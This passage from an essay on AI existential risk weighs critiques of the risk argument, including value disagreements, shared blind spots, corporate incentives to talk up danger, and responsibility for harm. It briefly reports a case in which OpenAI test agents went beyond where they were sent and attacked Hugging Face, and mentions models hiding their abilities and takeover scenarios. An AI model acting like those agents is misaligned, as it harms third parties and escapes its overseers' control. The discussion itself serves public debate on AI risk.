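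Much of this criticism targets people who want to build AGI, and a person can reject their values and still think what they are building is dangerous. If Gebru and Torres are right that the builders are reckless or contemptuous of other people, that is a reason to worry more about the response premise. Gebru and Torres recommend not building such systems, which would also remove most of the risk.

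The usual reply is that the origin of a claim does not determine whether it is true. Whether a system can copy itself to a new server does not depend on the politics of whoever first raised the question, and none of the five premises involves future generations or human enhancement. Concern about AI does not require longtermism either. A longtermist might say that if the future could hold 10^40 people, even a one in 10^20 chance of securing it is worth 10^20 lives on average. But someone who cares only about people alive today can also reach a worrying figure, because a 1% chance that everyone will die means about 80 million deaths on average.

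However, values do affect parts of the case. The definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's "potential", and people disagree about what that is. Suppose a billion people lived well on Earth for as long as it remained habitable, but never settled other planets. A longtermist who hoped for trillions of lives in space might call this an existential catastrophe, while most people would probably call it a success. Extinction leaves less room for this kind of disagreement, so estimates that combine it with lost potential are harder to interpret than estimates of extinction alone.

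Most authors in the field are men, and most come from wealthy countries, so they may also share blind spots. People with similar training may find the same scenarios plausible and overlook the same ways of preventing them, which matters especially when estimates rest on judgement. Funding could have a similar effect, although it does not dictate every conclusion. Thorstad, one of the argument's most persistent critics, told Into AI Safety that effective altruists had largely paid for his postdoctoral job and that he held a grant from a fund with Silicon Valley money. Wider participation would help most in deciding what to count as a catastrophe, how to rank it against other problems, and which restrictions people should accept.

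### Whether the idea serves AI companies

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction partly because they benefit from doing so. A company that warns its product could end civilisation is also telling investors and customers that the product is very powerful. Such warnings may also lead to regulation that large companies can afford and small ones can't. If a new law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half.

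Some statements by company leaders fit this suspicion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think that building the technology carries no risk. He added that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself. The two statements are consistent, but together they make the danger sound like a reason to admire the product and trust its makers.

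On the other hand, companies don't usually sell products by stressing their dangers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the risks of their products. A company that wants to avoid regulation also takes a risk by talking about disaster, since it may persuade the government to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise danger would have little reason to do this.

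Events in 2026 give the objection mixed support. When the US Commerce Department treated Claude Fable 5 as dangerous in June, Anthropic argued that the evidence was weak. The company's leaders were willing to describe advanced AI as dangerous in general, but they disputed a claim of danger that threatened a product on sale. This is roughly what we would expect if they had a commercial motive, although Anthropic may also have been right about the evidence.

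Other events fit the objection less well. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training and testing, which costs money and does nothing to impress customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies with large revenues from AI, so it would not burden start-ups. Dario Amodei's call for the leading developers to slow down is harder to judge. A joint slowdown could protect the leaders' position if it also held back the companies behind them, but it would delay the leaders' own products.

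Companies also disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, and Meta has as much commercial interest in the outcome as Anthropic does. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI chief executives believe superintelligence will overcome every social and organisational obstacle, and that some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to slow AI down, share this belief. These critics do not profit from selling AI, so a commercial motive can't be the only reason people believe this. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

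Commercial interest is a good reason to discount a company's claims about its own products, whether alarming or reassuring. It matters much less for evidence that outsiders can check, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests or METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Commercial interest is also a reason to ask who any proposed rule would exclude from the market, even for people who accept that the risk is real.

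### Who is responsible when a machine does harm

People who talk about rogue machines may make it sound as if nobody decided to build or run them. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine that the machine is sentient and that "there are no humans involved", which she called part of a concerted effort to hide what is going on. She was referring to the poorly paid workers, many in poorer countries, whose labour AI depends on. Ganascia, too, worries less about a machine with a will of its own than about people's dependence on AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies and public institutions may exaggerate how independent their systems are, and so obscure the human decisions behind them.

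A related argument holds that human failings are the real danger. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

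Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but they reject the conclusion that people should work on those failings instead of studying AI takeover. People can do both at once, and may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a safety inspector who had never considered that a model might hide its abilities would not know to check for it.

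The claim that every existential risk from AI requires a human failing also faces a dilemma over what counts as a failing. Several research groups could each do something sensible and produce results that are dangerous only in combination. If every mistake or oversight counts as a failing, including not foreseeing the combination, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance on what to do. Some failings may also be impossible to correct in time. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so much about AI risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

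The attack on Hugging Face shows why both descriptions are useful. If people say only that rogue agents attacked the company, they leave out OpenAI's decisions about how to build the test, what the agents could reach and who was watching them. The agents also went somewhere OpenAI had not sent them, which is left out if people say only that OpenAI made a mistake. Engineers need to know why the agents did that to prevent it from happening again.

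The argument that AI could be hard to stop is a reason for the people who build it to be more careful, not an excuse for them, because they may be unable to undo a mistake. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, despite talk of rogue agents. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company supplies the model, another provides the computers and a customer gives the agent its task, because each can blame the others.
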